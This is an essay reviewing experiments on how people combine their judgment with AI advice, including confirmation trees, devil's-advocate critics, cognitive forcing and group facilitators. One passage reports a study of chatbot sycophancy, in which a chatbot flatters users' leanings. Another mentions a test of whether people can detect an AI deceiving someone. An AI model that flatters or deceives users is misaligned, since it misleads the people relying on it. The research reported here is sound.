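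The tree was more accurate than advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled lead was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), though the interval included zero in four of the individual datasets. The comparison is somewhat uneven because advice takes only one person's time, while the tree needed a second person in some cases, from 20% with expert endoscopists to 49% with hotel reviews. (The paper's main results give the lower figure as 22%, but its table of costs shows 20%.)

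The lead depends on the AI usually being right, as it was in 77% of cases. In those cases the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice, but where the AI was wrong, it was 11.9 points less accurate. The difference comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements:

| When person and AI disagree | Person with advice ends up right | Second person is right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 34% | 71% |
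| The AI is wrong | 80% | 47% |

People with advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was correct. The second person had no first answer to defend, and so sided with a correct AI twice as often as people with advice did. But the second person also tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. For some datasets, the advice figures are estimates, because different people judged the cases with and without AI, and Berger and colleagues inferred changes of mind by comparing the groups.

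Accuracy depends heavily on who breaks the ties. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the weakest third of participants gained 17 points over working with advice when the tiebreaker came from the strongest third. When the tiebreaker came from the weakest third, participants at every level did slightly worse than with advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read cases first and use senior doctors only to settle disagreements.

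The tree still did better than explained advice in 11 of 16 versions, about the same in two and worse in three. Four of the 11 wins were marginal. Another three came from versions of the hotel-review task in which the software highlighted words or showed similar examples but gave no verdict, which makes it close to an analyser. The tree beat these by roughly 11 to 14 points. When the software displayed its verdict and its accuracy, people beat the tree by 6 points. The task was extreme, since people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, but it shows how much accuracy an analyser can lose by withholding a good answer from people who can't use the evidence.

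### Two ways to use advice badly

Berger and colleagues explain these results with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice. The hit rate *H* is how often people adopt the AI's answer when it contradicts theirs and is right. The false alarm rate *F* is how often they adopt it when it contradicts theirs and is wrong. If *h* is the person's accuracy and *a* the AI's, and their errors are independent, then on a question with two options:

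Accuracy with advice = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *h*)*aH*

Accuracy of the tree = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term in each line covers the cases where both are right, and the other two cover the disagreements. The result depends on how well people react to the AI when they get advice, and on how well the second person does the task in the tree.

The model then separates two faults that *H* and *F* mix together:

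Discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Bias: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Discrimination is the ability to tell good advice from bad, and is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. Bias, *c*, is the general tendency to reject advice (if positive) or accept it (if negative). The model correctly predicted which arrangement would win in 37 of 41 comparisons.

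An invented example shows the size of these effects. A person who is right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time judge 400 cases with two options each. If their errors are independent, both are right in 255 cases and both wrong in 15. They disagree about the other 130, and the AI is right in 85 of those and the person in 45. Using the reaction rates from the 10 datasets gives these results, rounded to whole cases:

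| Arrangement | Disputes settled correctly, out of 130 | Correct decisions, out of 400 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 45 | 300 | 75% |
| Person with advice | 65 | 320 | 80% |
| Second person breaks ties, at the measured rates | 82 | 337 | 84% |
| AI alone | 85 | 340 | 85% |
| Second person breaks ties, errors independent | 98 | 353 | 88% |

The person with advice settles half the disputes correctly, no better than a coin toss. The second person does much better, but beats the AI alone only if people's errors are independent of the AI's. The measured rates suggest that these errors are not independent. The 84% figure is rough because the calculation still assumes that the first person's errors are independent.

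In this example *d′* is 0.43 and *c* is 0.63, so the person is both poor at telling good advice from bad and too reluctant to take it. Removing the reluctance (*c* = 0) would raise accuracy from 80% to 83%. The best possible bias would raise it only to about 85%, because someone who discriminates this poorly can hardly do better than accept nearly all the advice. To reach 88% without any bias, the person would need a *d′* of about 1.35, roughly three times as high. Telling people to trust a good AI more can therefore bring them close to its accuracy, but to surpass it they need to get better at telling good advice from bad.

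### What an objection is worth

In the same 400 cases, 100 decisions are wrong, and a devil's advocate objects to all 400. Because it objects every time, an objection doesn't change the 25% chance that a given decision is wrong. Only the content of the objection can help the person.

Suppose that after an objection the person corrects a share *w* of their 100 wrong decisions and abandons a share *r* of their 300 right ones. With two options, the devil's advocate produces a net gain of 100*w* − 300*r* correct decisions, which is positive only if *w* is more than three times *r*. Someone who gave way to one objection in five, whether or not their decision was right, would correct 20 decisions and lose 60, and their accuracy would fall from 75% to 65%. For a person who is right 90% of the time, *w* has to be more than nine times *r*.

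A selective critic with the AI's 85% accuracy objects only in the 130 cases where it disagrees with the person. The person is wrong in 85 of them, so an objection raises the chance of a mistake from 25% to 65%. The net gain is now 85*w* − 45*r*, which is positive even if the person gives up right and wrong answers at the same rate. The absence of an objection is also informative, because the person is right in 255 of those 270 cases, or 94%. In the other 15, the person and the AI are both wrong, and neither the critic nor the confirmation tree can catch the mistake.

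When there are only two options, a selective critic that objects to one is in effect recommending the other. If people react to the objection as they react to opposing advice, they will reach the same 80% accuracy. The same is true of a hidden second reader in a hospital that shows its reading only when it disagrees. People might react better to an objection with good reasons than to a bare verdict, but the arithmetic can't show whether they do.

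The critic must also be more accurate than the person for its objections to be right more often than wrong. On two-option questions, this is true whether or not the critic's and the person's errors are independent. If the AI in the example were right 65% of the time, it would object 170 times, and the person would be wrong in 65 of those cases, or 38%.

### Whether the AI or the specialist should go first

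The calculations so far treat all errors as equally bad, but in medicine a missed disease is often worse than an unnecessary treatment. *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion* (Dai and Singh, 2024) models this difference for two uses of AI. As a gatekeeper, the AI assesses every patient first and refers only those it flags to a specialist, so it is an AI-first recommender for the flagged patients and decides alone about the rest. As a second opinion, the AI assesses the patient after the specialist, who then makes the final diagnosis.

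The model assumes that the first diagnosis acts as an anchor, an initial impression that people don't adjust enough. When the second diagnosis contradicts the first, the specialist accepts it with a probability that depends on the patient's risk and on the errors each party tends to make. Suppose that a gatekeeper AI flags a disease and the specialist finds nothing. The specialist's negative finding then prevails with this probability, up to a maximum of 1:

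(1 − risk)(1 − AI's specificity) ÷ [risk × (1 − specialist's sensitivity)]

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients correctly diagnosed, and specificity is the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. The top of the fraction is the chance that the patient is healthy and the AI raised a false alarm. The bottom is the chance that the patient is ill and the specialist missed the illness. In one of Dai and Singh's examples, the AI has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 62%, while the specialist has a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 95%. For a patient with a 70% risk, the fraction is 0.71, so the AI's alarm prevails 29% of the time. The specialist's negative finding always prevails when the risk is below about 62%.

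A gatekeeper never leads to more unnecessary treatment than a second opinion, because it sends many healthy patients home, but it also never leads to fewer missed diagnoses, because with a second opinion every patient sees the specialist. The gatekeeper therefore suits low-risk patients and the second opinion high-risk ones. With the figures above, a second opinion leads to more missed diagnoses than having no AI among patients whose risk is below about 15%, because the specialist sometimes drops a correct diagnosis when the AI disagrees.

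When a missed diagnosis costs much more than an unnecessary treatment, using no AI can be best for patients at intermediate risk, even if the AI is free. A gatekeeper then misses too many ill patients, and a second opinion still causes too many false alarms. In the same example, with costs of 150 for a missed diagnosis and 50 for an unnecessary treatment, Dai and Singh find that no AI is best for risks between 31% and 35%. By the model's own cost formulas, the upper limit should be nearer 37%. A second opinion becomes cheaper than a gatekeeper at 35%, but both still cost more than no AI at that point.

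The differences in this range are small. For a patient with a 33% risk, the expected cost is about 13.1 without AI, 13.2 with a gatekeeper and 13.5 with a second opinion. The range widens if the specialist is more sensitive or the AI less specific. The result assumes that specialists combine the two diagnoses imperfectly, since a perfect reasoner would never do worse with free information. Dai and Singh took their rule for anchoring from psychology and did not test it on doctors using AI.

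They also applied the model to data from 210 patients examined for glaucoma, an eye disease. They estimated each patient's risk from the records but assumed the accuracy of the specialists and the AI. If a missed diagnosis cost three times as much as an unnecessary treatment and specialists caught only 60% of cases, second opinions from a highly sensitive AI cut total costs by about 38% to 68% compared with no AI. Afroogh and colleagues cite this figure as a reduction in missed diagnoses, but it is a reduction in the simulated cost of missed diagnoses and unnecessary treatments combined.

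### When to automate and when to assist

A gatekeeper decides some cases alone and passes on the rest. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out which cases an AI gatekeeper should decide alone. Their method needs calibrated probabilities from the AI, meaning that of the statements it rates 70% likely to be true, 70% are true. They measured *V*(*x*), the share of cases that people classify correctly after seeing the AI's probability *x*.

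An AI that picks the likelier answer is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The best policy is to let the AI decide wherever this exceeds *V*(*x*), the accuracy of people who see *x*, and leave the other cases to people. For example, if the AI is 90% sure but people who see that figure are right only 80% of the time, the AI should decide. How much to tell people about the cases they keep depends on the shape of *V*. If its graph is bowl-shaped, as it was here, vaguer information never helps.

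To estimate *V*, the researchers had 1,501 people online judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw the probability given by GPT-4o, then a leading model, and could search the web. They earned more for accurate answers. When the AI was at 50%, they were right 62% of the time and so added something of their own. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it. A second experiment then compared five policies:

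| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's assessments | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its assessments | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

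If the AI had decided every case, it would have scored 73.3%. Dividing the cases therefore beat both full automation and ordinary advice. Once the cases were divided, showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

People made poor use of the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. An earlier study found that radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident. An interface that helps amateurs by making them doubt themselves may therefore do little for experts.

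The experiment did not include a critic, although overconfidence seems like a problem one could address. None of the five policies had people answer before the AI responded. The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see and not on how the AI words it, which rules out the arguments a critic would make. The researchers calculated that an ideal formula for combining people's answers with the AI's probabilities would reach 75.3% accuracy, barely more than the best policy. This suggests that there is little to gain from recombining the information people and the AI already have. A critic that prompted people to look up something new could still exceed that limit.

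People can add less accuracy when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues used their estimate of *V* to predict the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, without running a new experiment. With web access, Sol alone classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. The best policy would still leave 13.9% of cases to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Letting people decide every case after seeing Sol's probability would lower accuracy to 83.0%. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors. In 12 of them, the database's label was wrong or ambiguous, so Sol's true accuracy is probably higher.

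## Experiments with one person and one AI

Ma and colleagues tested the kind of critic that Agarwal and colleagues' experiment lacked. They recruited 140 people online for their news-sorting task of 20 short items. Each person worked with a recommender, an analyser or a devil's advocate. The AI was right on 90% of the items in one version and 65% in the other, and the researchers told participants which version they had. People in pilot tests got about 80% right, so one version was better than the participants and the other was worse.

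### Three roles on the same task

Everyone answered each item first, then saw the AI's output and gave a final answer. These were the main differences between the roles:

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Recommender better than both other roles | Analyser highest, but significantly better only than the devil's advocate |
| Over-reliance | Devil's advocate lower than analyser | Analyser and devil's advocate lower than recommender |
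| Under-reliance | Recommender lower than both other roles | Highest with the devil's advocate |

The result for the better AI arose because participants had more to gain from its answers than from their own, and the AI stated its answers only when it was the recommender.

The result for the weaker AI is harder to interpret, because the analyser may have helped people weigh the evidence or may just have influenced them less. Participants switched to the AI's answer most often with the recommender, whichever AI they had. Someone who is right 80% of the time usually does worse by switching to an AI that is right 65% of the time, so an analyser that everybody ignored would also have looked good. There is some evidence that the analyser did more than reduce the AI's influence. When both the AI and the participant's first answer were wrong, people did better with the analyser or the devil's advocate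 than with the recommender, but there were too few of these cases for a statistical test.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the devil's advocate consistently reduced over-reliance. With the better AI, however, the devil's advocate differed significantly only from the analyser, not from the recommender. That AI was wrong on only two of the 20 items, so each participant's over-reliance score depended on two answers.

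The devil's advocate never produced the highest accuracy. About 80% of participants' first answers were right, so its objections could raise accuracy only if participants corrected wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they abandoned right ones.

Participants were also reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate with either AI. With the better AI, they found it more mentally demanding than the analyser. With the weaker AI, they felt most free to decide for themselves when using the analyser. Ma and colleagues suggest that people prefer affirmation to being questioned, but they did not collect open-ended comments from participants. Participants may instead have disliked hearing objections to answers that were right four times out of five. A selective critic would have avoided many of those objections, but none of the groups had one.

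The experiment was a weak test of what a critic could do today. The groups had little more than 20 people each, and the task was easy. The AI's "arguments" were highlighted words, which a program called LIME picked out because they pushed the model towards or away from a category. The devil's advocate highlighted only the words that counted against the participant's choice. Highlighted words give a person little to think about, whereas a language model can at least explain what is wrong with an answer.

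Newer comparisons have mostly tested ways of presenting analysis. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a text and marked the words that supported their judgment. Some received a yes-or-no recommendation, while others explored the evidence without one. As the title indicates, the two designs led to the same performance but different bias, meaning how readily people reported a theme regardless of what the text contained. This difference could matter in medicine, where two equally accurate tools might lead doctors to miss different numbers of tumours.

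*From Text to Trust* (Li, 2025) tested showing people an AI recommendation along with a language model's explanations of how each feature of the case might have contributed to it. The explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions, whether they appeared together or one at a time. People did rely on the recommendation more appropriately when an algorithm chose which explanations to show, based on their predicted effect on the person. Which explanations people see therefore seems to matter more than how many they see, although an algorithm that selects evidence for its effect on the reader is no longer neutral.

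### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers.

Participants saw photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared at once, in one case with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs made people click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first. These were the results for picking the right ingredient:

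| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated from the rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged, probably because people who resisted more of the AI's bad suggestions also missed some of its good ones, as the last row suggests. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first works better than a 30-second delay.

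All of Ma and colleagues' participants answered first, so even the recommender included a form of cognitive forcing. The researchers did not test the more common AI-first design, and an analyser or critic might have done better against that.

The two experiments also measured over-reliance differently. Buçinca and colleagues counted only cases where people made the same mistake as the AI. This happened in 64% of the AI's errors with the ordinary designs and 48% with forcing. Ma and colleagues' formula counts any wrong answer, so it would give about 92% and 73% for the same designs, and 51% even for people who never saw the AI.

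Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. This finding has become a standard warning about cognitive forcing, but it rests mainly on correlations. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if people who trust a system follow its advice more often. Average ratings barely differed between designs. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system frequently averaged 3.78 for the ordinary designs and 3.62 for the forcing designs, a nonsignificant difference. People did rate the forcing designs as more complex.

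Forcing also helped people more if they scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions (both the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved at spotting the ingredient to remove.

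With generative AI, people often have to check a long document instead of a single answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group had to identify what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

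The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the group that imagined failures accepted it most often. The difference between them was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed", so the experiment doesn't show that either question worked better than no question. In a further analysis that adjusted for the task and the participant, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question. These results make it hard to accept Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the assumptions question was the most effective.

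Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but answering both did not significantly reduce over-reliance. A company that chose between these designs by asking its staff which one helped could easily pick a less effective one.

### Showing the evidence, or two answers

Miller proposed that evaluative AI give people evidence without a recommendation. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design in fact-checking but kept the AI's verdict on the screen. The 208 participants assessed eight claims. For each, they saw the verdict, a certainty figure and two documents they could open with a click. Two of the three groups also received a written explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

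The AI was wrong on half the claims. Participants used its verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, and the written explanations made no significant difference. Most participants (64%) opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. Convenience probably explains much of the difference, because the documents in this study were on the same screen. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, since 83% of participants without one opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one.

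Because everyone had both the verdict and the documents, the experiment can't show how people would do with the documents alone. In a pilot test, Warren and colleagues originally asked participants whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit. In the first three sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to get people to pay attention to the AI's output. This suggests that a verdict may add little when the evidence is short, readable and close at hand. The hotel-review task in the previous section was different, because the highlighted words meant little to people who could not already spot a fake review.

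A compromise is to show two possible answers and let the person choose. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test questions, people scored 28.4% alone and 38.3% with the two answers. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question from people who saw the two answers.

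Almost all the reliable gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. Participants also tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct, so the ranked pair worked partly as a recommendation of the first answer.

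These results complicate Ma and colleagues' suggestion that an AI could recommend an answer when its confidence is high and switch to analysis when it is low. This would make sense if people did better than the AI in the second case. In Ma and colleagues' experiment they usually did, because the weak AI was less accurate than its users. But in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people scored nine points below the AI on the questions where its confidence was lowest. Across their wider set of questions, people were right and the AI wrong only 8.9% of the time. Before switching roles, a system would need to estimate both its own chance of being right and the person's.

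Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people about the parts the model was unsure about. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 42 points on advanced science questions. Both figures are based on very few questions. The method did not help people detect deception. Given a conversation in which an AI might be deceiving someone about gardening, the model wrote sub-questions about gardening, so nobody had to consider whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

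### Talking and arguing with the AI

The experiments so far fixed the AI's role in advance. A chatbot has no fixed role, and it often flatters its users, which might seem a good reason to build a critic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested how much harm the flattery does. Each of the 1,500 participants completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more flattering.

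The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people further apart. The chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks that had a correct answer. The more flattering version did less to bring people together. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable, which counts against the idea that people simply want affirmation.

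Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had no critic, but it found that an ordinary chatbot already offers some counterarguments, so a critic would have to do better than that. It might, since people's decisions moved closer together when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments. But this is a correlation, and opposing arguments did not seem to influence people more than supporting ones.

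A chatbot can also switch to supporting a different answer during a conversation. In *Confirmation bias*, people who answered questions after consulting a language model did worse than the model alone. However, they moved towards the model's initial answer less often when it was wrong than when it was right, possibly because the model sometimes gave arguments for the correct answer later in the conversation. Someone who asked good questions could therefore get useful criticism from a model that had not been set up as a critic.

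*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* tested an AI set up to argue. In the study, 45 design students redesigned a website where residents report problems such as potholes to their city. After a first draft, 15 students reflected on their work unaided, 15 followed written guidance on thinking through conflicts between the people affected, and 15 faced an AI agent that raised such conflicts. The agent made eight objections in two rounds, each from the standpoint of someone the design would affect. One was that elderly residents might not use smartphones or computers. In response, a student who had planned a chatbot to answer every question online changed it to take down the details and pass people on to the city's call centre.

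Students who faced the agent edited 1.9 ideas on average, compared with 1.6 for those with written guidance and 0.5 for those who reflected alone. The agent group edited significantly more ideas than the students who reflected alone, but not significantly more than those with guidance. Since the guidance followed the same steps as the agent's instructions, much of the benefit may have come from the method rather than from having an opponent. The agent may still have kept students more productive than the guidance did. Students with written guidance added 0.8 new ideas, significantly fewer than the 2.1 that students added after reflecting alone, while those with the agent added 1.3.

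The experiment shows that criticism made students reconsider their designs. The researchers call the resulting edits improvements, but no outside judge rated the proposals, so we don't know whether the designs got better.

Students mostly enjoyed the agent, rating it 5.1 out of 7, although one complained that "they criticize me in every aspect I think of". Participants in Ma and colleagues' study disliked their devil's advocate, which only highlighted words and gave them no control over it. The students, by contrast, received specific objections and could close parts of their design to further criticism. Eleven of the 15 used this option to protect ideas they already had. Such control may make a critic more pleasant to use, but it also lets people shield the decisions that most need testing.

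### From online tasks to expert work

Short online experiments are good at isolating the effect of a design because researchers can assign people at random, show everyone the same cases and check decisions against known answers. If one group over-relies on the AI less, the design is a likely cause. The cause is harder to identify in ordinary workplaces, where the staff who choose to use a critic may already be more careful.

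The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over, partly because the AI in these experiments was wrong so often. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, it was wrong about a quarter of the meals. Their figures imply that forcing raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 where the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that was wrong one time in 20, forcing would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. This estimate is rough because people may become less suspicious of a better AI, and because the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad.

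The participants were also not experts in what they were judging. Xu and colleagues note that their results might have been different with specialists, particularly on the advanced science questions. An expert may recognise a bad suggestion that an amateur cannot check, but may also be harder to persuade when the AI is right. Experiments with doctors are therefore needed to find out whether answering first improves diagnosis.

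The tasks leave out much of what experts do. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) points out that most studies of language models as decision aids used simple or generic tasks. Ma and colleagues gave participants all the information they were allowed to use, so an objection could only make them reread the same news item. A doctor at work might respond to an objection by ordering another test, and a critic may be most useful in such cases. Warren and colleagues hid the sources of their documents to keep participants' prejudices out of the results, but professional fact-checkers depend on knowing who made a claim.

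Finally, the experiments were too short to show how people adapt. A 30-second delay adds six minutes over a dozen photographs of meals, but a radiologist who reads 100 scans a day would lose 50 minutes. Ma and colleagues' participants used the devil's advocate for about 20 minutes. A doctor who had to answer it every day might get better at judging its objections, or might start dismissing them without reading them.

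## Experiments with groups and with several AIs

Members of juries, hiring panels and hospital treatment meetings may go along with a majority while privately disagreeing. Groups can also trust AI too easily. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites the same researchers' earlier finding that groups over-rely on AI more than individuals do. An AI that objects might help with either problem, depending on what it objects to.

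### Challenging the AI or the majority

Chiang and colleagues put 350 people into 120 groups of two or three. The groups read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Members answered alone, saw the prediction of a program called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and then answered again. The majority's final answer became the group's decision. A devil's advocate run by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, joined the discussion in all but the control groups.

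Some devil's advocates opposed RiskComp's prediction, and others opposed the group's initial majority answer. The static versions posted three short critiques at the start. The interactive versions checked every new message and replied only if it gave reasons for the answer they had to oppose. The table compares each version with having no devil's advocate.

| Devil's advocate | Group accuracy | Following RiskComp when it was right | Following RiskComp when it was wrong |
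|---|---|---|---|
| Against RiskComp, interactive | Higher | No significant change | No significant change |
| Against RiskComp, static | No significant change | Perhaps slightly higher | No significant change |
| Against the majority, interactive | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Against the majority, static | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

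The only statistically significant gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly six or seven percentage points. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the design had no effect, was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With 12 comparisons in the table, one result of this strength could easily be due to chance.

The interactive critic of RiskComp also raised accuracy mainly where groups needed help least, on the defendants for whom RiskComp was already more accurate. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp without any Black defendants who had fewer than ten earlier adult offences. On the profiles that groups saw, it was right 37.5% of the time for such defendants and 62.5% of the time for everyone else. The critic had access to RiskComp's predictions but not to information about its training, so it could not identify which predictions deserved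 the most suspicion.

Members of the groups with this critic rated their own performance lowest, although their groups were the most accurate. They also found their teammates' information less useful than the control groups did (3.8 against 4.4 out of 5). Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the discussion uncomfortable. Staff ratings would therefore be a poor guide for an employer choosing a critic, as ratings were in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment on checking AI-written plans.

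Challenging the majority may have failed because GPT-3.5 argued badly. It repeated itself and asked about facts that were not in the profiles. One participant proposed to "let the devil dance by its own". A current model would make better objections.

### One junior and three seniors

Unlike many colleagues at work, the members of those groups were equals. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) created a hierarchy by dividing 48 people in South Korea into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group had to choose a new team leader and a contractor. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. The seniors also believed they would decide whether the junior earned a bonus, but the researchers paid everyone the same.

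For one of the two decisions, GPT-4o posted a polite counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages. This raised the juniors' satisfaction with the process from 3.9 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, and their satisfaction with the outcome from 4.1 to 5.0. The seniors were slightly more satisfied too. The juniors' psychological safety (how safe they felt disagreeing) rose from 3.7 to 4.1, but this increase could be due to chance.

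A larger experiment, by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, had 96 people in 24 groups and added a second design. The junior could send the AI a private message, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. The seniors did not know about this channel, and the AI kept posting its own counterarguments so that nobody could tell them from the junior's. An earlier draft, *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, gives the juniors' average ratings:

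| Junior's rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay was meant to protect juniors, but it left them feeling less safe and more marginalised. Interviews suggest this was because juniors who used the relay could watch the group dismiss their own arguments. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Lee and colleagues report that the relay increased juniors' participation, but the draft's figures show that juniors wrote longer messages, not more of them, and the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

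The two experiments probably share data, because juniors who saw only counterarguments have the same average psychological safety (4.08) and standard deviation in both. If they are the same 12 people, the second experiment does not independently confirm the first, and the table would also understate the harm done by the relay. The counterargument juniors would have started at 3.67, so the other 12 must have started at about 4.83 before falling to 3.17.

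Neither task had a correct answer, so these experiments could not measure accuracy. Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences 80% of the time, so the counterarguments mostly made juniors happier about decisions that went against them. That could still matter to a worker. The worry in the case for adversarial design was that a nurse would have to keep answering an AI's objections, but in these experiments the AI questioned the people in charge, and the person with the least power felt less alone.

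### Helping a group share what it knows

An AI can also help a group without raising objections. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested a collaborative AI facilitator on 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group of five had ten minutes to pick one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Each member had only some of the 30 facts about the cities. Taken together, the facts favoured Eldoron, but each member's share favoured Myloria. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because a group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know.

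In one experiment, GPT-4o posted a message to some groups every 90 seconds, calling on quiet members and keeping track of pros and cons. Other groups had a human facilitator, a written reminder to share information, or no help. Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more facts than unaided groups. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of the unaided ones. People found the AI distracting but thought no worse of their group.

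The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Only 23% of the groups with the AI chose Eldoron, against 31% of the unaided groups, a difference that could be due to chance. If groups had counted the good and bad points they mentioned, Eldoron would have won in 63% of the groups with the AI and 60% of the unaided groups. Many groups therefore had the facts they needed and still chose the wrong city. They gave facts about Myloria, which everyone had favoured from the start, almost twice the weight of facts about Eldoron.

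A critic might have helped here by asking why the group was discounting Eldoron's advantages, but no group had one. Challenging the majority achieved nothing in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, though the task there was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, which nobody can work out from eight facts. These groups could have found the answer in their own chat.

### What an AI's objection is worth

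Research on human groups gives a reason to doubt that devil's advocates of any kind are effective. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and others found that people assigned to disagree influence a group less than people who sincerely disagree. Chiang and colleagues hope that a language model can avoid this problem by offering "genuine opposing viewpoints".

A model told to oppose whatever the majority thinks isn't expressing a genuine viewpoint. When a colleague sincerely disagrees, the group learns the colleague's argument and that someone who considered the case reached a different conclusion. An assigned dissenter provides only the argument. Better models can improve the argument, but they can't provide the second piece of information as long as they are told to object every time.

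None of these group experiments tested a selective critic, which comes closer to sincere dissent because its objection reveals a different conclusion. Chiang and colleagues also told participants in advance that a devil's advocate would join them, so everyone knew its objections were assigned.

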